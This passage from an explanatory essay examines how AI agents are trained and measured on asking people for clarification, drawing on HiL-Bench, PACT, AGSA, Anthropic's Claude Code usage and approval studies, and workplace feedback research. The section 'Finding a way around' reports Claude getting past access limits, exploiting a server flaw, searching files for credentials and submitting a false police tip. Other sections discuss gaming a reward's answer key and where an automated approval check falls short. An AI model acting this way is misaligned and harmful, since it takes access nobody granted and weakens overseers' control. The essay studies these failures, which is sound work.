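Trinh and colleagues also trained a model to ask. They used Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks. They tested each version on 30 new tasks of each kind. Ask-F1 would have made a poor reward, since it gives one number at the end of a long task and doesn't identify which questions helped. They replaced it with three simpler payments:

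- The agent gets 0.3 points for a question that targets an unresolved gap.
- It loses 0.1 points for a question that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved gap.
- At the end, it gets the share of gaps it found, between 0 and 1.

An agent that finds three of four gaps with six questions gets 0.9 - 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.35 points. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent solves the task, so if it solves more tasks after training, it is because the answers helped.

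The chart in *HiL Bench*, the copy of the paper on Scale's website, gives these results:

| | Before training | After training on the other kind of task | After training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask-F1, database** | 18% | about 30% | 46% |
| **Ask-F1, software** | 4% | about 12% | 21% |
| **Solved, database** | 11% | – | 24% |
| **Solved, software** | 1% | – | 7% |

Training on the same kind of task raised both precision and recall, so the model did not just ask more questions. Training on the other kind produced a little under half the gain in Ask-F1. There were only 30 test tasks of each kind, so the increases in tasks solved amount to about four more database tasks and two more software tasks.

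### When a question pays

The reward implies a rule for when to ask. Let p be the chance that a question targets an unresolved gap. Ignoring the final payment, the question is worth

0.3p - 0.1(1 - p) = 0.4p - 0.1

on average, and silence is worth 0. A question therefore pays whenever its chance of being relevant exceeds 25%.

The final reward lowers this threshold, because each new gap the agent finds also raises the share it has found. In a task with four gaps, a relevant question is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, and the threshold falls to 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. It is 14% with three gaps and 17% with five. An agent can therefore gain points overall while asking five irrelevant questions for every relevant one.

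Trinh and colleagues write that withholding the final reward from an agent that finds no gaps stops it from learning never to ask questions. This rule changes nothing, because the final reward depends on the share of gaps found, which is already zero for that agent. An agent that asks nothing scores 0, which is better than the negative score of an agent that asks only irrelevant questions. A model that starts out asking poor questions could therefore learn to stop asking. Only the larger reward for relevant questions counteracts this, and the model has to ask some relevant questions by chance before it can learn from that reward.

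Ask-F1 implies a different rule for when to ask. An extra question raises the expected value of 2h / (n + k) if its chance of being relevant exceeds h / (n + k), which is half the current score. The trained model scores 46% on database tasks, so its threshold would be 23%, close to the 25% implied by the rewards for single questions. At a score of 90%, the threshold would be 45%. An agent that optimized Ask-F1 would therefore become more selective as it improved, whereas the training reward's threshold is fixed.

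The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose there are five gaps. One agent asks two questions, both relevant, and guesses the rest, while another asks 16 questions and finds all five.

| | Training reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Two questions, two gaps found** | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 57% |
| **16 questions, five gaps found** | 1.5 - 1.1 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 48% |

Training would favour the second agent, which may well be the better choice because only it can finish the task. But the person has to answer 16 questions, and neither formula includes what the person's time is worth or how much harm a wrong guess would do.

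### What a fixed answer key can teach

Trinh and colleagues write that Ask-F1 "architecturally prevents gaming through question spam". This holds for spam, because under the training reward the agent with 50 questions would score 1.2 - 4.6 + 0.8 = -2.6, well below an agent that asked nothing.

Agents can also exploit a reward in subtler ways than spam. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that every term a designer adds to a reward gives the policy something new to exploit. Here the obvious target is the answer key, because annotators choose which facts to remove and their choices probably follow patterns, such as undefined thresholds, vague adjectives and pairs of conflicting rules. An agent could raise its score by asking for the definition of every vague adjective, without estimating how unsure it was about any of them.

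The key also penalizes good questions that the annotators did not anticipate. Suppose the key for the clean-up job covers the meaning of "unused" but not the failed backup. An agent that asks whether to continue without a backup loses 0.1 points and receives the reply "irrelevant question". Such cases are less likely in HiL-Bench because the annotators checked that the agent can complete each task correctly once it has the registered answers. In real work, nobody has a complete list of what the agent should ask about, and the gaps that nobody anticipated are often the most dangerous.

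Another limitation is that the simulated human, like the one in the Oversight Game, never tires and always answers correctly. When a question doesn't match the key, the reply makes that clear, so the agent can try another for 0.1 points. An agent trained only with this simulated human has no reason to learn to question an answer or to save its requests for when they matter.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that their model learned "to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it", and take the transfer between databases and software as their strongest evidence. The transfer is encouraging, since the two kinds of task have little content in common. But both use the same question tool and the same sort of answer key, and every task has at least three gaps. A model could learn that tasks in this format always have gaps and that narrow questions get answers, and it would then ask on complete tasks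 too. The most direct test would be to measure how often the trained model asks when nothing is missing, but the published results do not include this.

There is also evidence that some agents miss gaps mainly because they are reluctant to ask. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench without training them. They told Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that it must ask questions, would fail if it didn't, and should not infer answers from the existing code. Its success rate rose from 7% to 53%, and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. The instructions could not have given GPT-5.5, the model behind Codex, a new ability to sense its own uncertainty. Training could have improved Qwen3 similarly, by making it more willing to ask and teaching it to word questions more narrowly.

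Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, reached only 12% when given the same demand to ask, and 15% with the best set of instructions. It improved most when the researchers removed a clause that had let it skip a question if it thought the code contained the answer. Reluctance therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the same instruction can affect two agents very differently.

Questions can be rewarded without an answer key by measuring how much the reply helps. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a second, frozen model to estimate the probability of the right result with and without the reply. The reward for the question is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. A question whose reply raises the probability from 20% to 60% earns log 3, or about 1.1, while one whose reply raises it from 90% to 95% earns about 0.05. This method could give full credit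 to a useful question that nobody anticipated and almost none to a question with an obvious answer.

This method still needs a known correct result for every training task and a simulated user who knows what the real one would want. It also compares getting a reply with getting no reply, rather than with what the agent could have found by itself, so an agent could earn a reward by asking the administrator for a date that was in the next file.

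### Credit for warranted silence

In HiL-Bench's reward, silence earns nothing even when it is right. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, published in May 2026, reward correct silence directly. Their simulated household robot helps a person over several days. Each hour it works out what the person is trying to do and what help they need, and it can ask about either before acting. The reward depends on whether the robot would have made a mistake without asking, and c is the cost of a question:

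| | The robot needed to ask | The robot did not need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| **It asks** | 1 - c | -c |
| **It acts alone** | -1 | 1 |

Let q be the chance that the robot needs to ask. Asking is worth q(1 - c) - (1 - q)c = q - c on average. Acting alone is worth (1 - q) - q = 1 - 2q. The robot should therefore ask when q - c > 1 - 2q, which gives

q > (1 + c)/3.

If questions are free, the threshold is one third. At c = 0.2 it is 40%, and at c = 0.5 it is 50%.

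A needless question leaves the robot 1 + c points worse off, because it loses c and gives up the 1 point it would have earned by acting. He and colleagues describe the penalty as mild because -c is a small number, but this leaves out the forgone point. A missed question leaves the robot 2 - c points worse off, the difference between 1 - c and -1. At c = 0.5, each mistake loses it 1.5 points. Because a needless question forfeits the point for acting, the robot should act alone at a 30% risk of error even when c is 0.

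Such a threshold may suit a robot that might bring the wrong cup, but it would be reckless when unpaid invoices are at stake. For any c between 0 and 1, the threshold stays between one third and two thirds, so no value of c would make the agent ask about a 10% risk. The designer would have to raise the penalty for a missed question. If that penalty is M instead of 1, the threshold becomes (1 + c)/(2 + M). With c = 0.2 and M = 20, the agent asks when the risk exceeds about 5%.

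He and colleagues also trained a version based on learning to defer, with separate penalties for asking and for acting wrongly. As in Chow's rule, if the penalty for an error is five times the penalty for a question, asking is justified when the risk of error is above 20%. This version and the one trained on the four-part reward had the best balance between accuracy and number of questions. A model prompted with two examples also helped accurately, but it asked the most questions. The two trained versions often asked a lot at first and less as they learned the person's habits.

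To compare methods, He and colleagues use Clarification Utility, which is accuracy divided by 1 plus the average number of questions per step. A robot that helps correctly in 80 of 100 steps and asks 10 questions scores 80/110, or 73%. One more question raises the score only if its chance of turning a failure into a success exceeds the current score, so a question with a 70% chance of preventing a failure would slightly lower this robot's score. As the robot becomes more reliable, a precautionary question needs a higher chance of preventing a failure to raise the score. He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure penalizes every question equally. It also treats every failure as equally serious.

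The people in these experiments were simulated too, by programs that had an exact description of each person's needs. An automated judge used those descriptions to decide afterwards whether a question had been necessary. Outside a simulation, someone would have to make that judgement.

### Letting people rate the requests

The person who receives a request is an obvious candidate. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, a paper from ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, train a system called AGSA on people's ratings of its requests. One agent learns to drive a simulated car, for example, while a second, the gating agent, decides when to hand control to a person. Each request leads to four steps:

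1. The person takes control for a few moments.
2. They rate whether the situation really called for them to step in.
3. They judge whether this stretch of driving went better than their previous one.
4. The gating agent learns from both judgements, and the driving agent gets -1 point for the action just before the request.

The gating agent estimates the long-run value of asking and of not asking, and chooses whichever is higher. Xue and colleagues designed it this way because simpler triggers had failed. A trigger based on uncertainty failed to activate when a car was heading in a dangerous direction, since an agent can stop being uncertain about a dangerous place after a few visits. A trigger that imitated human interventions asked needlessly near hazards, because people had been overcautious there. People find it easier to rate a request afterwards than to decide in real time whether to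 take the wheel.

They prove that the car does at least as well under this shared control as under the better of the two drivers alone, minus an allowance of 2ε/(1 - γ)², where ε is the largest error in the reward learned from people's comparisons and γ is the discount factor. The experiments are better evidence than this proof, because the allowance can exceed the largest possible total reward. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the allowance is 200 points, but if the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the total can't exceed 100. The guarantee is then meaningless unless ε is below 0.005.

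College students with little or no experience with the driving simulator trained the system over a connection with random delays. In the tests afterwards, the agent drove alone.

| | Share of training steps that involved the person | Successful test drives | Safety cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGSA** | 40% | 40% | 51 |
| **Requests imitate people's interventions** | 47% | 0% | 66 |
| **Requests follow uncertainty** | 87% | 0% | 55 |
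| **Person watches constantly (best of two methods)** | 100% | 19% | 63 |

Participants also found AGSA less tiring than the two methods that required constant watching. On a five-point scale of how much concentration the training demanded, they rated AGSA 1.6 and the other two 4.5 or more. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that well-timed alerts lowered robot operators' workload.

The ratings of requests account for only part of the improvement. Xue and colleagues removed each kind of feedback in turn on three simulated walking and running robots. On the robot where the feedback mattered most, the score fell from 118 to 100 without the ratings and to 36 without the comparisons between stretches of control. In that experiment, a program calculated both kinds of feedback from the simulator's rewards and value estimates. The study with people did not test the ratings separately.

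AGSA also uses requests only during training. The driving agent loses a point whenever it gets into a situation that prompts one. This makes sense for a car that should eventually drive alone. But if an agent should keep asking, and the same policy both acts and asks, the penalty would be a mistake because the agent could avoid it by staying silent.

A person can also rate only what they can see. The floor operator in Tong's warehouse, who doesn't know about the collapsed bracket, might rate the robot's warning as needless. A gating agent trained on such ratings could learn to wait until the danger was obvious, when its request would be sure to get a good rating but might come too late. And since people rate only the requests they receive, they never rate the agent's failures to ask. To correct that, someone would have to review a sample of the moments when the agent stayed silent, including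 many where nothing was wrong.

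## How deployed agents ask and how people respond

In most experiments so far, the agent asked a simulated person who always had time to answer. Agents in commercial use ask programmers and office workers who are busy with something else. Much of the evidence about these exchanges comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and Claude Code, an agent for programmers.

### Training an agent to pause

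Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask by putting it in ambiguous scenarios and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of assuming. Claude's constitution, which also shapes its training, favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions.

According to Anthropic, the difficulty is that an agent can fill some gaps by itself, while others are questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. In its example, an agent is submitting receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent doesn't know the cap or which other rules apply, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Some employees would welcome the question, while others would wonder why the agent hadn't just opened the file.

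Anthropic accepts that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of its usefulness. But the training it describes reinforces only pausing. If every scenario is ambiguous, an agent that always pauses scores as well as one that recognises ambiguity. By contrast, the household robot that He and colleagues trained also earned a point for acting alone when it didn't need to ask. Anthropic may well use scenarios where asking is unnecessary too, but it doesn't mention any, and it doesn't compare Claude with a version that lacked the training it describes.

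### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic cites usage data as a sign of the training's effect. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the sessions rather than reading them themselves.

In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more often on complex tasks, but their rate rose more slowly. The researchers then sorted samples of stops and interruptions by cause, and these were the most common:

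| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To offer a choice of approaches** | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| **To gather diagnostic information or test results** | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| **To clarify a vague or incomplete request** | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
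| **To get missing credentials or access** | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| **To get approval before acting** | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Disclosing a fault is not among Claude's five main reasons for stopping. This may only be because Claude reports faults in its closing summary instead. People supplied context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and Claude could probably have asked for some of that information first.

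Anthropic takes the higher asking rate on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, and that product features may affect the figures. The warning deserves more weight than the interpretation, because complex tasks usually take more steps, which would raise the asking rate even if an agent paused at random with no sense of its own uncertainty. An agent that stopped to ask on one step in 50 would average 0.4 questions in a 20-step task and two in a 100-step task.

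The increase could also be too small. Suppose 5 of 100 simple tasks and 40 of 100 complex ones need a person, and an agent asks in 10 of the simple tasks and 20 of the complex ones. It asks twice as often on complex tasks, but even with the best possible choice of when to ask, it makes 5 needless requests and misses 20 cases that need a person. Judging an agent's questions therefore requires knowing which decisions needed a person. HiL-Bench calculates Ask-F1 from a list of planted gaps, but ordinary usage logs have no comparable list.

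The same data offer a better reason to care about the agent's own questions: people check fewer individual steps as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between one stop and the next) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in, although it notes that they may also be attempting harder tasks.

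People can watch an agent well enough during a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, roughly one in 1,000, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people will watch for that long. Among agents that other companies build on Claude, a person had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

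Only 0.8% of the actions in the data appeared to be irreversible, so a reviewer could manage the requests if agents had to ask before each one. But the share could be much higher in some tasks. A clean-up job consists largely of deletions, and whether a deletion is irreversible depends on whether there is a working backup.

### Finding a way around

Claude's habit of asking more on harder tasks did not stop it from getting past restrictions that should have made it ask. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of behaviour:

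- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used URL-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

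In the last two kinds of cases, Claude ran into a limit and found a way around it. The limit was a good reason to ask, because it meant somebody had not granted the access Claude was about to take. Claude could have reported that the data required a fee and let a person decide whether to pay it or do without the data.

In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip through a web form. On July 18, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False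 Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

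Training on ambiguous scenarios is meant to cover this sort of gap. The instructions listed several forbidden actions, and the model came across an unlisted one that plainly belonged with them. There may have been nobody available to answer a question during an automated test, but the model didn't need a reviewer to decline to proceed, which is the third option in the constitution's list. The incidents show that the training has not made stopping reliable, though they can't show how often Claude stopped correctly in similar situations.

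Programmers at Anthropic have seen the same pattern in their own work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it overeager behaviour, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. When a user asked one agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project), it issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A third agent met a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials instead of asking for access.

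A one-line question would have been enough in each case. The first two agents seem to have settled on one interpretation without noticing any others, much as the GPT models did on HiL-Bench. The third agent almost certainly noticed the error but treated it as a technical problem. Rewarding only success may encourage this, for the same reason it teaches agents to guess.

### People who approve almost everything

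A well-timed request does no good if the reviewer approves it without reading it. In manual mode, Claude Code asks users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure is weak evidence of how carefully users read the prompts, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the requested actions were safe.

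Anthropic tested reviewers on commands that it knew were dangerous. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the researchers were evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran even if approved.

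The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which a separate model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

This decline is approval fatigue, the loss of attention as requests accumulate. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. A tester who has just approved a run of harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. A prompt before every command is uninformative, just as Tong's warehouse operator learned nothing from a robot that asked before every grab.

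The testers also added little as a second check. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These catch rates change the value of asking in the earlier off-switch example, where deleting the accounts had a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth -20. If the administrator approves every harmless deletion but blocks only a share c of the harmful ones, asking is worth

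0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 20 × (1 - c) = 1 + 6c.

Acting alone was worth 1, so the gain from asking is 6c:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions blocked | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| **Infallible administrator** | 100% | 6.0 |
| **Automated check** | 89% | 5.3 |
| **Testers early in a session** | 17% | 1.0 |
| **Testers on average** | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| **Testers after 50 prompts** | 5% | 0.3 |

If each interruption carries a penalty of 0.5, the agent should ask at the start of the session but act alone by the end, even though the danger is the same. If the reviewer also refuses 3% of harmless deletions, the gain from asking falls by another 0.7 × 10 × 0.03 = 0.21, which is most of what remains after 50 prompts.

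The testers wrongly approved 86% of dangerous commands, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. People can adjust how careful they are only after they notice what is at stake.

The testers had little at stake, however, because they worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. A programmer guarding a company's only customer database would probably catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval. The commands were clearly dangerous, and automated checks are better suited to such commands than to a case like the unpaid invoices, where the command looks ordinary and the danger is in the data.

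Anthropic has some similar evidence from real work. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions are not typical.

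Users reject 39% of the plans in which Claude Code sets out its whole approach before starting, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, not because they see a danger. Still, users who reject plans this often aren't approving them by reflex. A plan probably gets more attention because it arrives once, before the work starts, and covers choices the user has opinions about.

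A plan covers only what the agent knows when writing it, and most of the gaps in HiL-Bench, like the unpaid invoices, appeared only during the work. Approving a plan is therefore most useful if the agent checks in again when it discovers something that would have changed the plan.

### Handing routine approvals to a machine

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Actions the check classifies as safe go ahead. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

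This could make the agent's own questions more effective, since users would no longer see them among dozens of routine prompts. Neither the tester study nor the usage data measures whether people read rare questions more carefully. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do next, so the useful request came from the check's judgement rather than Claude's.

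The check also makes mistakes, including about what users have agreed to. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 overeager actions from real sessions and found that it missed 17% of them, or about nine. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, it treated a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions to fix the problem but found no change that was worth its side effects.

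The check reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not use them to get an action approved. It left out the results mainly because they might contain hostile instructions. In tests, including both also made the check worse at catching overeager actions.

The clean-up job shows a drawback of this design. The administrator asked the agent to delete accounts that nobody had used for three years, and the agent's command does exactly that. The 310 unpaid invoices and the failed backup appear only in the results of earlier commands, so the check would probably allow the deletion. Anthropic has since given the check more context, such as whether a project has unsaved changes before a command that would discard them, but Anthropic can't anticipate every fact of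 this kind. Only the agent has seen the invoices, so the administrator will hear about them only if the agent mentions them. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

### Predicting when people want to step in

Agents can also learn to make fewer needless requests from the moments when people intervene unprompted. For *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people working with a web-browsing agent. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own choosing. Participants could pause the agent, take over and hand control back at any step.

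People stepped in to correct errors, break the agent out of loops and operate menus it couldn't handle. They also stepped in to express preferences they had not thought to mention. Someone who asked for toothpaste, for example, might think of the brand they wanted only when they saw the agent choose a different one. More careful instructions would not have prevented this last kind of intervention, because watching the agent brought the preference to mind.

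The 20 participants fell into four groups: those who almost never intervened, those who stepped in late and finished the task themselves, those who traded control with the agent throughout, and those who made short, early corrections and then handed control back. A question that suits one group would annoy another, so Guo and colleagues trained models both on everyone's interventions and on those of particular groups. At each step, a model received the page, the history and the agent's proposed action, and predicted whether to ask the user or continue.

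The test set had 251 steps, and people had intervened at 37 of them. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply these counts:

| | Times it asked | Interventions it predicted (of 37) | Needless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always ask** | 251 | 37 | 214 |
| **Gemma 27B before training** | 222 | 34 | 188 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 75 | 16 | 59 |
| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 67 | 12 | 55 |
| **GPT-4o** | 44 | 8 | 36 |
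| **Gemma 27B after training** | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| **Never ask** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training Gemma, an open model from Google, to predict when a person would intervene raised its accuracy from 23.9% to 85.3%. An agent that never asks would get the same score, because the trained model's eight correct requests offset its eight needless ones. Most of the improvement came from asking less often. Before training, the model asked at nearly every step and so caught nearly every intervention, but afterwards it missed 29 of 37. Half of its remaining requests came when a person wanted to step in, a much higher share than for the untrained models. The other models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may predict better.

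Guo and colleagues then built the trained models into the browsing agent, so that it asked only when it predicted an intervention. Users' ratings were 36.8% higher on average than those for the earlier agent, which had let people confirm or intervene at every step. Only 16 people rated the new agent. Four had taken part in the original study and volunteered to return, and the other 12 had never used the earlier agent. They rated qualities such as effort, control and speed, so the ratings do not measure whether the agent asked before its serious mistakes.

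A deeper problem is that these models learn when people do intervene, which can differ from when they should. Guo and colleagues left participants who almost never intervened out of the training data because there was nothing to predict. A model trained on them would have learned never to ask, whether they were satisfied with the agent's work or not looking at it. The same problem would arise with the testers in Anthropic's study, who hardly ever objected after 50 prompts. A model trained on their refusals would send fewer requests late in a session, when people are least likely to notice a mistake without being told.

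## Why people ask for feedback and why they hold back

Employees often face the same choice as the database agent. They can ask a manager whether they are doing something properly, or carry on and hope that they are. Organisational psychologists have studied this choice for more than forty years. Their work is useful here because people, like agents in training, can both gain and lose by asking, and those gains and losses don't always match what would improve the work.

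The research began in 1983 with Susan Ashford and L. L. Cummings, who treated feedback as a resource that employees seek rather than something managers give them once a year. *What can higher education learn from feedback seeking behaviour in organisations?* (Joughin, Boud and colleagues, 2020) describes the two ways employees get feedback. They can ask someone directly, which is called inquiry, or watch what happens around them, such as whether the manager forwards their reports unchanged, which is called monitoring.

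Monitoring takes up nobody else's time and doesn't reveal that someone is unsure, but the signs are easy to misread. Agents can monitor too. The database agent could read the company's retention policy, or notice that the administrator approved its last twelve deletions. If it concludes from this that the thirteenth is fine, it has gathered feedback without seeking oversight, because the administrator never learns that it was unsure.

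According to Ashford and Cummings, employees weigh the value of feedback against the drawbacks of asking for it. Feedback helps them mainly by letting them correct mistakes and find out what others expect. Asking takes effort, and it also shows onlookers that they need feedback, which may look like weakness or a lack of confidence.

### Three motives

In their 2003 review, *Reflections on the looking glass*, Ashford, Blatt and VandeWalle sorted two decades of studies by motive. People with an instrumental motive want to reach a goal, such as doing their job better. Those with an ego motive want to protect their opinion of themselves, and those with an image motive want to manage other people's opinion of them (impression management).

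The instrumental motive may be two separate motives. *A self-motives perspective on feedback-seeking behavior* (Anseel, Lievens and Levy, 2007) distinguishes wanting to know how well one is doing from wanting to improve. An employee can want an accurate assessment without intending to change anything.

Ego and image motives can lead people to ask for feedback or to stay silent. An employee might keep a doubt from the boss for fear of looking incompetent, or ask for comments on a presentation that obviously went well in order to impress. Dahling, O'Malley and Chau's *Feedback Motives Scale Guide* (2015) therefore measures five motives by asking employees to rate statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement about impressing others is "I can appear very competent if I ask for feedback from the right people".

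The guide also gives the correlation of each motive with how much employees ask for feedback and how much they avoid it. A correlation runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means the two measures don't rise or fall together.

| Motive | Asking directly | Avoiding feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **To do the job better** | 0.25 | -0.06 |
| **To impress others** | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| **To feel good about oneself** | 0.21 | 0.30 |
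| **To avoid looking bad** | -0.15 | 0.37 |
| **To avoid feeling bad about oneself** | -0.09 | 0.47 |

The desire to improve and the desire to impress are about equally related to asking for feedback, so it's hard to tell why someone asks from how often they do. Avoiding feedback is a better clue, because the desire to impress is related to avoiding it as well as asking for it, as one would expect if people ask about their good work and keep quiet about the rest. But these findings come from employees' reports about themselves, and someone who asks in order to impress may not admit it on a questionnaire.

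### Asking in front of an audience

In *Conveying More (or Less) Than We Realize*, Ashford and Northcraft (1992) tested whether people hold back from asking for feedback to protect their image. They had 67 students each play a manager answering ten office memos on a computer. After each answer, the student could request a paragraph of feedback on the possible responses. Some students worked in a private cubicle, while others worked with two observers about ten feet away. The researchers described the observers either as evaluating the student or as being there for other reasons.

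The researchers also varied how often students thought it was normal to ask for feedback. Some students saw figures suggesting that earlier participants had asked 8.8 times on average, others saw an average of 1.2, and the rest saw no figure. The table gives the average number of requests out of ten.

| What students believed was normal | In private | Watched | Watched and evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
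| **1.2 requests** | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| **No figure given** | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| **8.8 requests** | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| **All students** | 6.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Students made about two fifths fewer requests for feedback when observers were evaluating them. The observers could see everything on the student's screen except the feedback, so students were avoiding being seen asking, rather than having others see bad feedback. Students who were observed also said they were more nervous about asking, and this nervousness statistically accounted for much of the drop.

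Telling students that everyone asks raised the number of requests but didn't remove the effect of the audience. But each of the nine groups had only about seven students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate reduction in that effect.

In a second study, Ashford and Northcraft tested whether the students were right to worry. They sent a short story to managers at a small college, and 312 replied. In the story, a colleague called Bob comes to the manager's office the day after giving a presentation. In one version he asks for feedback on it, and in the other he asks for a copy of an article. The managers then rated Bob's ability and prospects.

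Asking for feedback raised this rating from 3.80 to 4.18 when the story described Bob as a superior performer, but barely changed it, from 2.96 to 2.93, when the story described him as average. Strong performers who avoid asking to protect their reputation may therefore be making a mistake, which Ashford and Northcraft call the "fundamental feedback error". Average performers have more reason for caution, although they probably need the feedback more.

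The managers were judging an imaginary colleague who asked once. Ashford and Northcraft wonder whether a fifth or tenth request would look as good. If reviewers judge agents the same way, the same question could earn credit for an agent with a strong record but not for one with a weak record.

### Who asks, and whether it helps

Anseel, Beatty and colleagues (2015), in *How are we doing after 30 years?*, combined the results of 69 articles on feedback-seeking at work. These are some of the average correlations with how much employees seek feedback, corrected for measurement error:

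| | Correlation with seeking feedback |
|---|---|
| **Valuing feedback** | 0.44 |
| **Having a supportive and challenging leader** | 0.33 |
| **Often receiving negative feedback** | 0.26 |
| **Often receiving positive feedback** | 0.23 |
| **Confidence in one's ability to do the task** | 0.21 |
| **Job performance** | 0.07 |
| **Being unclear about one's role** | 0.00 |
| **Being unsure whether good work leads to rewards** | -0.12 |
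| **Seeing feedback-seeking as costly** | -0.17 |
| **Years in the organisation** | -0.19 |

The figure for cost combines two ways of getting feedback, asking for it and monitoring. Employees who saw feedback as costly asked for it less (a correlation of -0.25) but monitored about as much as others (-0.01). If a designer raises the penalty for requests, an agent might likewise ask less but still try to work out what the administrator wants, using approvals and old files.

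Across nine studies with 1,546 people, those who were unclear about their role sought no more feedback than anyone else. This is surprising because most researchers had assumed that employees seek feedback to reduce uncertainty, and because an agent in the off-switch game has more reason to wait for a person when it is less sure of itself. Asking may clear up confusion, so that people who ask a lot end up less confused, or confused employees may also be the most afraid of looking confused. Correlations can't separate these explanations, but they are evidence against assuming that doubt by itself makes people ask.

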